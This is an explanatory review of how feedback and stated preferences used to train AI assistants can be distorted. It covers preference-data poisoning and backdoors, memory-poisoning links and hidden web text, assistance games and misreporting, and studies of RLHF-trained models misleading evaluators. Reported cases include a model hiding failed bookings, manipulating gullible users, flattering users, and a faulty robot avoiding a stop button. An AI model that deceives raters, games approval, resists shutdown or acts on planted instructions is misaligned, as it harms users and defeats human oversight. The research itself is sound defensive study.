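Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, derived a minimum number of flips for DPO with a similarly simple model. Imagine that training has already reached the policy the attacker wants. The honest data, together with the penalty for leaving the starting model, then pull it back with some force g. Each false label can cancel only a limited amount of this pull, so

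number of flips ≥ g / (2β)

where β is the setting that controls how strongly DPO ties a policy to its starting model. If g is 100 and β is 0.1, the attacker has to reverse at least 500 labels. Even that may not be enough, because the available comparisons may not push in the right direction, and finding the best ones to reverse is computationally hard.

According to the formula, honest data also protects a model when the honest raters disagree with the attacker. Doubling the number of similar honest comparisons then roughly doubles their influence, and so doubles the minimum number of flips. Adding more comparisons that have no bearing on what the attacker wants doesn't change that minimum.

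Some attacks involve no dishonest ratings, so checking the honesty of raters would not detect them. Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, attacked models that read images as well as text. They altered training images in ways people can't see, but left every prompt, answer and preference correct. With 2% of the data altered, the attack succeeded up to 98% of the time, for instance in making a model mistake one politician for another. The attacker needs the weights of the model that the developer starts from, which anyone can download for an open model but not for ChatGPT or Claude.

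### Whether the number or the share matters

Most of these studies report the share of the data that an attacker poisoned. Collecting more feedback protects a developer if an attack's success depends on that share, but not if it depends on the number of false ratings. In that case, 200 false ratings are as dangerous among ten million as among two thousand.

The strongest evidence for the number needed comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. The poisoned documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, but 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

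Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained existing models on examples of good answers. One backdoor in GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to reach a success rate of 80%, whether the training set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. But they didn't test preference data. Their poisoned examples contained the exact text the model was meant to produce, which a rater choosing between two outputs can't supply.

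*SilentCall* (2026) reports another test suggesting that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. Across 161 training runs, the researchers tried to plant a hidden action in an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. They never succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data, and often succeeded with about 1,000 or more. These results show that a large share can't make up for too small a number. They are weaker evidence about what happens when clean examples outnumber poisoned ones by a hundred to one, because the researchers varied the clean data only from 795 to 3,181 examples.

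The number needed also varies greatly between behaviours. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), researchers tried to plant a harmful action in an agent by poisoning the text used in its early training. Even with 50,000 poisoned documents, 200 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, the trigger worked on only about 1% of prompts at the end of training. With ten times as many, it worked on 20%, counting any prompt where it succeeded at least once in 32 attempts. So 250 documents aren't enough for every behaviour. Because the total amount of text stayed the same, the share of poisoned documents also rose tenfold, and the tests can't show whether the number or the share made the difference. The researchers ran each test only once.

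### The theory behind the share

The case for the share often cites Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*. They asked how many false comparisons an attacker has to add to a data set to make the trained system follow a policy of the attacker's choice. For RLHF with a simple reward model, they proved that the attacker never needs more than about

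(λw² + 2nw) / 0.278

where n is the number of clean comparisons, w measures the size of the reward weights that the attacker wants, and λ is the strength of the developer's penalty on large weights. If λ and w are both 1 and there are 1,000 clean comparisons, this comes to about 7,200, or seven false comparisons for every clean one.

The formula gives an upper limit on the number of false comparisons an attacker needs. It proves that 7,200 are enough in the example, but a cleverer attack might succeed with far fewer. Yang and colleagues describe the result as showing that the number needed grows in proportion to the data set, but an upper limit can't show that.

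Nika and colleagues also proved a lower limit for DPO, which behaves in the opposite way. The attacker needs at least about

λd² / 0.278 − n

comparisons, where λ is now the penalty for moving away from the starting policy and d is roughly how far the attacker wants to move it. If λ is 1 and d is 10, the attacker needs at least 360 comparisons when there is no clean data, and 260 when there are 100 clean comparisons. With 1,000 clean comparisons the formula gives a negative number, which tells a developer nothing. The proof subtracts n because it has to allow for the possibility that all the clean data happens to help the attacker. In practice, honest raters usually prefer something else.

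So this theory doesn't establish that an attacker needs to poison a large share of the data. The minimum derived by Yang and colleagues supports that idea better, because it grows with the amount of honest data that opposes the attacker.

### Why the results differ

Whether the clean data contradicts the attacker explains most of the conflict. A trigger phrase appears nowhere in honest training data, so honest examples, however many there are, provide no evidence about what should follow it. Hillel and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their fake-news result. They say the false votes all pushed in one direction, and the ordinary feedback was mostly about other things, so it couldn't cancel them.

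In Nika and colleagues' theory, the attacker has the much more ambitious goal of controlling the system's behaviour on every prompt, including those where honest raters have said what they want. The attacker has to outweigh those raters, and a larger data set has more of them.

An experiment by Souly and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained GPT-3.5 to switch from English to German after a trigger. Mixing large amounts of unrelated clean data with the poisoned examples barely weakened the backdoor. But further training on 100 examples of German questions with English answers, which teach roughly the opposite behaviour, brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%.

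The order of the training data matters too. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the beginning, enough clean training afterwards reduced the attack's success rate to almost zero. An attacker who submits every vote in one week may lose influence as the developer keeps training, but spreading the votes out may preserve it.

These results suggest that when people rate assistants, the share of dishonest ratings matters on common questions and the number matters on rare ones. A landlord who wants to change the standard advice about deposits has to outvote the tenants who rate it honestly. A company that wants the assistant to praise an obscure product may have no honest raters to outvote, and more feedback about other products won't change that. None of the experiments tested this directly by varying how many honest raters voted on the attacker's question.

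### From small models to deployed assistants

The models in these experiments had 13 billion parameters or fewer, except for GPT-3.5, whose size OpenAI hasn't published. Size alone probably doesn't protect larger models. Souly and colleagues found that the same number of documents worked at every model size they tried, and in Sanderson and colleagues' tests, the combined attack on RLHF succeeded only on the larger models. But a small model that already picks false headlines a third of the time may be easier to mislead than one that is rarely wrong about the subject.

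Hillel and colleagues did one test on a more capable model, GPT-5. Their prompts got it to produce the false statement in 43% of 150 attempts, so the first step of the attack works on a commercial model. They couldn't test the second step because only OpenAI can train GPT-5 on the votes.

Commercial training also differs in ways that could change the number of votes an attacker needs. In the experiment with Zephyr, the model learned only from the feedback in the training set, whereas Meta and OpenAI combine user votes with other reward signals. The learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the model, matters too. When Souly and colleagues raised it sixteenfold, the number of examples needed for an 80% success rate fell from 90 to 20. Companies don't usually publish these settings.

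Even if the effect on training depends on the number of false ratings, sampling can make their share of the pool important. Suppose a company has ten million rated conversations and trains on a random 100,000 of them. An attacker who needs 200 false ratings in the training set must place about 20,000 in the pool. If the pool doubles and the company still trains on 100,000, the attacker needs about 40,000. This protection is weaker if the company selects conversations on unusual subjects to make its data more varied, because it would then pick more of the attacker's conversations.

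The experiments show that a few hundred false votes can change what a model prefers, but not how many it would take to change ChatGPT. A developer could find out by adding votes for a harmless invented fact to a copy of its feedback data, training a test model on that copy in the usual way, and asking the model about the fact.

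## Stated preferences and who can distort them

Unlike a rating, a stated preference can change an assistant's next answer. If a tenant's profile says she prefers short answers, the assistant reads that line along with her question. Anyone who can edit the line can change what she is told without having to outvote honest raters.

### What people say, do and would want

Suppose the tenant asks how to recover her deposit. Her profile asks for short answers, but after each one she asks several more questions, which suggests she would rather have the detail. She also doesn't know her deadline for disputing the deductions is tomorrow. If she did, she would want the assistant to skip the explanation and help her file the claim tonight. The assistant would therefore reply differently depending on whether it followed her stated preference, her behaviour or her informed preference, meaning what she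 would want if she knew the relevant facts.

People leave things out when they state their preferences. Quanta Magazine quotes the Stanford computer scientist Dorsa Sadigh, who expects most people to say that they want a self-driving car to avoid collisions. But very cautious cars drive slowly and brake so often that their passengers feel sick.

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. This works reasonably well until people make mistakes. If the tenant misses her deadline, that doesn't mean she wanted to lose the money.

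Her informed preference is probably the best guide to what would help her, but nobody can observe it, so an assistant has to estimate it from what she says and does. That preference may not exist. *The Specification Trap* argues that assistance schemes of this kind assume a "true utility function", a single scale on which a person ranks every outcome. If some values have no common scale, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought, the assistant has nothing to estimate. A tenant who cares about both her money and her landlord's goodwill may have no settled view of how much money that goodwill is worth.

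### The assistance game

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that a machine should have no goal except to satisfy human preferences, should start out uncertain about what they are, and should learn about them from human behaviour. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a game, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. It has two players, a human and a robot, who both receive the reward

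R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ describes the human's goal. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value and revises these as it watches her. An instruction is one more action for the robot to learn from, so the robot treats it as evidence about her goal and doesn't have to follow it to the letter.

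Quanta gives the example of a robot deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for a woman called Harriet. The robot thinks the room could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with an average of +10, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. Suppose every value in that range is equally likely. If the robot asks first, Harriet will accept in the 60% of cases where the room is worth having, and in those cases it is worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 18 on average, provided she answers truthfully.

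*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the assistance game as a signalling game, in which one player sends a message and the other acts on it. In most signalling games the two players want different things, but here the robot receiving the message is trying to benefit the human who sends it. She has every reason to state her goal truthfully, because a robot that knew it would choose whatever was best for her, and no lie could get her anything better.

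A person may still act in a way that doesn't literally reflect their preferences. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a woman can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. Two staples are then worth 1.02 to her, slightly more than one of each, which is worth 1. But if she makes two staples, a robot that takes her choice literally will learn only that she prefers staples, guess that she prefers them strongly, and make 90, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her.

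She gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1, and her choice slightly misstates her preference. This does no harm because it leads the robot to the action that serves her best, which is the robot's purpose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise designers to expect experienced users to teach this way.

### When several people share the machine

The argument for honesty depends on the robot serving one person. Suppose Ann and Ben share the robot, which chooses whatever gives them the greatest total benefit. Ann values only paperclips, at 1 each. Ben values a paperclip at 0.4 and a staple at 0.6, but can claim to value only staples, at 1 each.

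| | 90 paperclips | 50 of each | 90 staples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's benefit | 90 | 50 | 0 |
| Ben's true benefit | 36 | 50 | 54 |
| True total | 126 | 100 | 54 |
| Ben's benefit according to his false report | 0 | 50 | 90 |
| Total after the false report | 90 | 100 | 90 |

If Ben is honest, the robot makes 90 paperclips. If he exaggerates, it makes 50 paperclips and 50 staples, so he gains 14 and Ann loses 40. If Ben had the robot to himself, he would get 90 staples by telling the truth and would gain nothing by exaggerating.

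Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) showed in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that this problem is general. The robot serves the group, but each person wants the best result for themselves, so the game is no longer fully cooperative. They found that Gibbard's theorem about voting rules that involve chance also applies to robots that learn by watching people act. Learning from people's actions instead of their votes therefore doesn't by itself remove the reason to mislead.

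An earlier version of the work, by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), gives an example with two people who each show a robot one route across a small grid whose squares have three features. The second person values the first two features, with weights of 0.9 and 1, and doesn't care about the third. Whether this person does best by showing the route they really prefer depends on what the first person values. That route is best if the first person values only the first feature, but a different, misleading route is better if the first person values only the third.

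The misleading route overshoots what the person wants because the robot in this example learns to match the average of the two demonstrations. If one person spends 4 steps on a certain kind of square and the second wants the robot to spend 10, the second can get this by spending 16, since 4 and 16 average to 10. Fickinger and colleagues found that a computer can work out the best misleading route quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation offers little protection. As with false ratings, though, the misleading person needs some idea of what the other person demonstrated.

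People can also distort a shared decision by keeping quiet. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) models a group whose members find it a burden to reveal their preferences and decide how much to tell the AI systems that represent them. If Alice and Bob want similar things, Alice reveals little as long as Bob reveals enough for both of them. If they want different things, she starts to reveal more once Bob's information could move the decision away from what she wants. In either case, the AI would be wrong to treat her silence as indifference.

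A personal profile is close to the one-person game, since the tenant gains nothing by misleading an assistant that only she uses. A workplace assistant is closer to the shared robot. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on tasks with several users. The interfaces had no separate roles for different people, so everyone's requests had to go into a single user message with names attached. Even leading models often failed to keep consistent priorities when the requests conflicted.

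The researchers suggest that a model without a clear rule for settling conflicts may favour whoever writes most assertively. If so, a colleague could gain by exaggerating even though the assistant never adds up anyone's benefits. The tests don't establish this, because they measured whether models followed a given order of authority, not whether users could gain by lying.

### When lying has a cost

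Fickinger and colleagues found that people have less reason to mislead a robot when they experience the results of the choices they show it. Suppose three coworkers each pick a lunch today, and a robot will order the most popular choice for everyone tomorrow, breaking ties at random. One of them values the three options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and expects the other two to pick her second and third choices. If she picks her favourite, the three options tie, and tomorrow's lunch is worth 0.33 to her on average. If she picks her second choice, it wins, and tomorrow's lunch is worth 0.4 to her.

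The false choice gains her about 0.07 tomorrow. But if she also has to eat the lunch she picks, she loses 0.1 today, so she does better by choosing her favourite. Fickinger and colleagues calculated that, in this setting, a third of all possible preferences give a person an opportunity to gain by misleading the robot when the demonstration has no consequences. The share falls to a ninth when today's lunch matters as much as tomorrow's.

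A penalty of this size doesn't always keep people honest. In a test on the grid, the second person had a reason to be honest only when their own route mattered to them more than about 100 times as much as the robot's later behaviour. The opposite is true of a landlord who wants to influence the advice given to thousands of tenants, because he cares far more about that advice than about any single request he makes.

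Behaviour is nevertheless harder to fake than a statement, which a person only has to type. Fickinger and colleagues argue that users wouldn't have corrupted Microsoft's Tay if it had learned from their work accounts, where posting abuse could have had consequences for them.

### When the machine's model of people is wrong

An assistance game also depends on the machine interpreting people correctly. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed what can happen if it doesn't. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth

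2 − 52θ

where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. The robot is supposed to learn from the human which it is, but there is a 10% chance that a programming error has changed the minus sign to a plus. A faulty robot believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

Nothing the human says can stop the faulty robot from taking the risky action, because her instructions only give it information about θ, and its faulty formula rates that action higher whatever θ is. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so it causes a loss of 50. This lowers the average result by 2.5, more than the 2 that the robot can gain at best. A stop button doesn't help, because the robot treats a press as more information about θ.

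If the designers instead force the robot to obey the button, the human can get an average result of 0.9. But a faulty robot may avoid situations where she can press the button. Carey concluded that a robot should obey a stop command even if its designers got only one small, carefully checked part of it right.

Defenders of assistance games reply that a serious enough error can break any method, and that a robot can protect itself by considering several models of people instead of one. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) gives this reply some support. In its simulations, people were still learning which options they liked. A robot that assumed they already knew almost always left them worse off than if they had no robot. A robot that treated them as learners generally did better, even when it was wrong about how they learned, though some wrong models still made it fail.

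The robot's model of people can therefore be inaccurate, but it must allow for the possibilities that matter. Carey's robot assumes that the person chooses the best action more than 99% of the time and otherwise acts at random. A robot like this cannot conclude that someone is exaggerating, so it will take Ben's false report as a sign of a strong preference.

According to *AI Alignment*, a 2023 survey, some researchers have dropped the assumption that people play an assistance game perfectly. Their robot responds to a model of how people actually behave, which is hard to make accurate. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that fully solving an assistance game still takes too long for a robot to do while it is helping someone. For now, the theory is more useful for judging how an assistant treats its users than for building one.

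### Telling a lie from a mistake

A robot that allows for lies needs some way to recognise them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't provide one. They describe a person as a goal and a planner, meaning whatever turns the goal into behaviour, including the person's skills, biases and mistakes:

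behaviour = planner(goal)

An observer sees only the behaviour. For any goal, some planner would produce that behaviour, so the observer can't rule out any goal without assuming something about the planner.

In their example, a poker player called Alice holds a very strong hand. Her opponent, Bob, can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and have worked out that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he will win. Both explanations fit the call, even though the goals are exact opposites.

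Occam's razor, the rule scientists often use to choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well, doesn't help here. If we reverse both the goal and the planner in a sensible account of someone's behaviour, the person now has the opposite goal and is as bad at pursuing it as they were good at pursuing the original. The behaviour is the same, and the description is hardly any longer. Some absurd accounts are even simpler than the sensible one, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.

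People still judge one another's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They hope a few such assumptions would let a machine learn the rest from data.

The same problem arises when a landlord gives a thumbs-down to correct advice about deposits. He may want the advice to be accurate but misunderstand the law, or he may understand the law and want the advice to favour landlords. A single rating is consistent with both explanations. If he rates accurately on every subject except deposits, a lie looks more likely, but people also make honest mistakes that suit them.

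The developer could ask him why he gave the rating. But his answer is also behaviour, and a liar can say that he misread the statute. To tell a lie from a mistake, the developer has to assume something about people, such as that someone who made an honest mistake will usually change the rating after reading the law. This assumption is reasonable, but the ratings can't confirm it, and a careful liar could change one rating to protect the others.

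If a lawyer can establish that the advice was correct, the developer can discard the landlord's rating without knowing whether he lied or was mistaken. The distinction matters more when no expert can settle the question, such as how firmly a letter to a landlord should be worded. It also matters for prevention, because explaining the law may help a mistaken rater but won't change what a dishonest one wants.

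### Preferences that someone else writes

So far, people have stated their own preferences, but assistants with a stored memory let a third party state one on a user's behalf. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were doing this to promote themselves, a practice it calls AI recommendation poisoning.

Most major assistants accept ordinary web links that open a new conversation with a prompt already filled in. A company puts such a link behind a button labelled "Summarize with AI". When a reader clicks it, the assistant receives a prompt to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. An assistant that stores the instruction to remember the company later treats it as the reader's own preference.

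Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. The researchers traced the practice to free tools that add such buttons to a website. The makers of these tools advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

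These figures count attempts. Microsoft gave no success rate and said that the effect varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in Copilot, Microsoft's own assistant. But the count covers only links in email, so it probably misses many buttons on websites. The evidence is still much better than what exists for false ratings.

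The businesses have an ordinary commercial motive, and the attack takes little effort. A law firm that wanted to influence an assistant through ratings might need hundreds of false votes. To plant a memory in the assistant, the firm needs only one click from each reader, and there are no honest votes to dilute the result. The effect is limited to the people who click, but they may be looking for a lawyer.

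A false memory planted in an AI agent can also last. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, from August 2026, describes a warning from the security company Forcepoint that an agent may read hidden text on a web page, store it as a fact, and rely on it weeks later in an unrelated task.

In terms of the assistance game, the machine is wrong about who is speaking. It treats the message as evidence of the user's goal when it is evidence of the company's. The user hasn't lied or made a mistake, so rewarding honesty would not help. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, study a related problem in agents that negotiate for one person while talking to another. They argue that such an agent has to stay loyal to the person it represents, rather than aim to help "whoever you are talking to."

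Microsoft says it filters known attacks, separates users' instructions from outside content, and lets people view and delete what Copilot has stored. But users have to know to look for an entry before they can delete it, and someone who once read a law firm's website may not find it odd that the firm is listed as a trusted source. An assistant could record where each entry came from and ask before saving any that arrived through a link. As in the hotel example, when it is unclear whether the user wants something, her answer is more useful than the assistant's guess. The question has to name the source, because a user who sees only "Remember this firm?" may assume the suggestion came from the assistant.

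## When the AI influences the people who rate it

An assistant can change what a tenant reports without anyone planting a false memory or voting dishonestly. Her feedback is sincere but induced, because she judges the answer using a belief that the answer itself gave her.

Training on approval can reward an assistant for changing the rater instead of helping them. In an invented example, a tenant consults an assistant ten times during a long dispute. If it always gives sound advice, she approves of seven answers and dislikes the three that contain bad news. If it instead spends the first two conversations persuading her that lawyers who disagree with it secretly work for landlords, she approves of neither answer, but afterwards she trusts whatever it says and approves of the remaining eight. The assistant gets one more approval by manipulating her than by giving sound advice, even if all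 eight answers are wrong.

More generally, if it takes k conversations to change the rater, persuasion earns more approval over n conversations whenever

n − k > 0.7 × n, which simplifies to n > k / 0.3

With k = 2, persuasion is advantageous from the seventh conversation on. The assistant doesn't need to intend this, because training makes approved answers more likely regardless of why raters approved them. A developer can rule out this kind of slow persuasion by training only on single answers, but a single answer can still mislead a rater.

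### Raters who were paid to be right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 student programmers, who had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, which gave them a reason to be careful and honest.

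| Task, and what training rewarded | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so the rise wasn't due to a lack of effort. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed training target caused the earlier results.

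Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments already included invented evidence, but it was sometimes irrelevant, and an argument could start by supporting one answer and end by supporting the other. After RLHF, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent and used plausible statistics. The programs also became more tangled, so evaluators gave up reading them and relied on a few quick tests of their own, which the programs tended to pass. One program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

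Both models had about 7 billion parameters, and the programming result is less direct evidence about human feedback because the two tests only imitated the way people check programs. Evaluators with more time might have caught more mistakes, but three minutes is probably longer than most users spend before pressing thumbs-up.

### How training amplifies agreement

An assistant can also win approval by agreeing with people. Researchers call it sycophancy when an AI endorses a user's belief even though the belief is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes this more common. Their analysis starts from the ideal result of RLHF, in which

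new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty for leaving the starting model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the starting model endorses a tenant's false belief in 20% of its answers, and that the reward model scores every endorsement 1 point higher than every correction. If β is 1, training raises the share of endorsements to about 40%. If β is 0.5, so that training pushes harder, the share reaches 65%. If the reward model instead scores corrections 1 point higher, the share falls to 8% with β at 1. A model that almost never endorses the belief has little to amplify, since a share of 0.1% would rise only to about 0.3%.

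The gap in scores comes from the raters' choices, but it doesn't simply follow the majority. When the Bradley-Terry formula fits those choices exactly, the average gap equals the average of ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of raters who prefer the endorsement in a given pair. Suppose 60% prefer the endorsement in nine pairs, and 1% do in a tenth pair where the endorsement is absurd. The nine pairs contribute 3.6 and the tenth contributes −4.6, so correction gets the higher average score. If nearly all raters reject blatant flattery, their rejection can therefore outweigh a mild preference for agreement in other pairs.

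Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's wrong guess to factual questions. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the guess and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The endorsements scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers next had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where endorsements had scored higher and fell on the others, so the same reward model can have either effect, depending on the question.

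The researchers conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who asks the question also rates the answer. A tenant who holds a false belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it, while an independent annotator may know the belief is false. They didn't test this, but if they are right, training on users' thumbs-up data is more likely to produce sycophancy than training on annotators' ratings of answers to other people's prompts.

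As a remedy, they propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the example with a gap of 1 point, it is exactly 1. To apply the penalty, the developer needs a program that reliably detects agreement, and prompts where the user is known to be wrong. Agreement is often implicit, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn forms of agreement that the detector misses. Even if applied perfectly, a penalty of this size would leave the assistant as sycophantic as it was before RLHF.

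### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's account of the update it withdrew shows that a company can miss this problem despite several kinds of testing. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company decided to release the update because users had responded well.

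The trial measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and by which answers users preferred. Training had used the same kind of signal, so a model that had learned to win approval without being more helpful would do well in both training and the trial. The expert testers used a different standard, and OpenAI later concluded that it should have paid more attention to them.

It is harder to say how much of the change came from user ratings. OpenAI wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift. But the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI didn't publish a test that separated these causes. Its account also doesn't establish that the model had changed anyone's beliefs, since many users may simply have enjoyed being agreed with. User feedback was also among the signals OpenAI was watching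 when it recognised the problem, two days after completing the release.

### Simulated users and a model that singled some out

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when user approval is the main training signal. They started with Meta's open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users played by another language model, which rated the conversations thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings with KTO, then used the updated model in the next round. They ran this procedure in four settings.

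| Setting | What the simulated user brings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | A strong wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking help | A request for a ticket, which the booking tool fails to get | Hide the failure |
| Advice on an action | Doubt about whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks |
| Political questions | A question that reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

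Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In the booking setting, users couldn't see the tool's error message and tended to give a thumbs-down if the model mentioned it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. At other times it questioned whether the trip was a good idea, or kept asking for details as if it hadn't yet tried to book. Harmful behaviour increased similarly in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

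In these first experiments, every user rewarded the harmful behaviour. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users reward good advice and only a minority reward encouragement of harm. Each conversation included a short description of the user, with hints about how independent or gullible they were. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harm when talking to them while treating everyone else properly. It still did so when the susceptible users weren't described as gullible.

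The model could tell this minority apart from the other 98%, so the majority didn't outvote them. The majority's honest ratings taught the model how to treat people like themselves, but gave it no reason to treat the minority the same way. The result resembles the backdoors that attackers plant with false feedback, though no attacker was involved here.

Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety training to each round. This reduced the harmful behaviour very little, even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could have misled a developer who relied on them. Those tests were a poor guide anyway, because tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no difference between the original model and the harmful ones, and showed none at all when 2% of users were susceptible.

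The researchers also used a second AI, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but it worked poorly where the harm was subtle. In the booking setting, the model stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of their trips, which the judge was less likely to flag. In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained.

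When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning nearly always presented harmful advice as good for the user. A developer who read the reasoning to check the model's intentions could therefore be reassured by a model that had learned to do harm. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this is weak evidence that the model planned to manipulate anyone.

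The study's main limitation is that all its ratings came from simulated users. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble and wrote the instructions that determined how these users voted. They call the advice setting unrealistic, because a user who takes the harmful action always has a good experience, but they argue that a small minority of real users voting this way would be enough to cause the problem. That minority probably exists, but its members may be harder to identify from real conversations than from a written description. The other reward signals that companies use might also outweigh the harmful votes. The experiments show that approval can teach a model to exploit a few people, but they don't measure how often deployed assistants have learned to do so.

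### Learning processes that the learner can influence

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) precisely defines the underlying fault for an agent that learns its goal while already acting on it. The learning process is riggable if the agent's choice of actions can change, on average, which goal it ends up with. The process is uninfluenceable if facts beyond the agent's control determine the goal, so the agent's actions can only reveal it.

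Their example is a child who will adopt whatever career a parent recommends. Being a banker is worth 10 to a child who wants to be a banker, and being a doctor is worth 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor. If the parents agree, the child learns the same thing from either, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child chooses a goal by choosing whom to ask. A child who wants the highest score asks the mother. The child would ask her even if doing so loses 1 point, since 9 is still more than 1, although losing that point is a waste for a future banker and a future doctor alike.

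An agent can manipulate some processes even if it can't change the average. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent can choose beforehand to be rewarded if its opponent wins instead. Whichever it chooses, it is equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win. But if it makes the swap, it can earn its reward by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

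A riggable learning process can also give an agent a reason not to learn. In one simulation, both parents would have said "doctor" if asked, but an agent that hadn't asked treated "banker" and "doctor" as equally likely to be right. It pursued the banker's money without asking, an outcome it valued at 4.9 points but which was worth −0.1 by the parents' standard. Similarly, an assistant might gain by never asking a tenant whether its advice had worked.

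The assistant can't change ratings that the developer collected before training, although the rated answers may have misled the raters. The process becomes riggable when the developer keeps collecting ratings from people whom the assistant's latest version has influenced, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

### Where legitimate persuasion ends

People's preferences change too, and an AI can help to change them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, whom an AI can expose to conspiracy theories. At first Bob values an exposure at −100, but the first one makes him a believer, and he values each later one at +100. If he scores each exposure as he feels at the time, three of them are worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that plans at least three steps ahead to maximize his total score will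 therefore make him a believer.

Looking only one step ahead prevents this kind of influence but can encourage others. Clickbait, for example, pleases people immediately but makes them trust a recommender system less later, so the system has to look further ahead to learn to avoid it.

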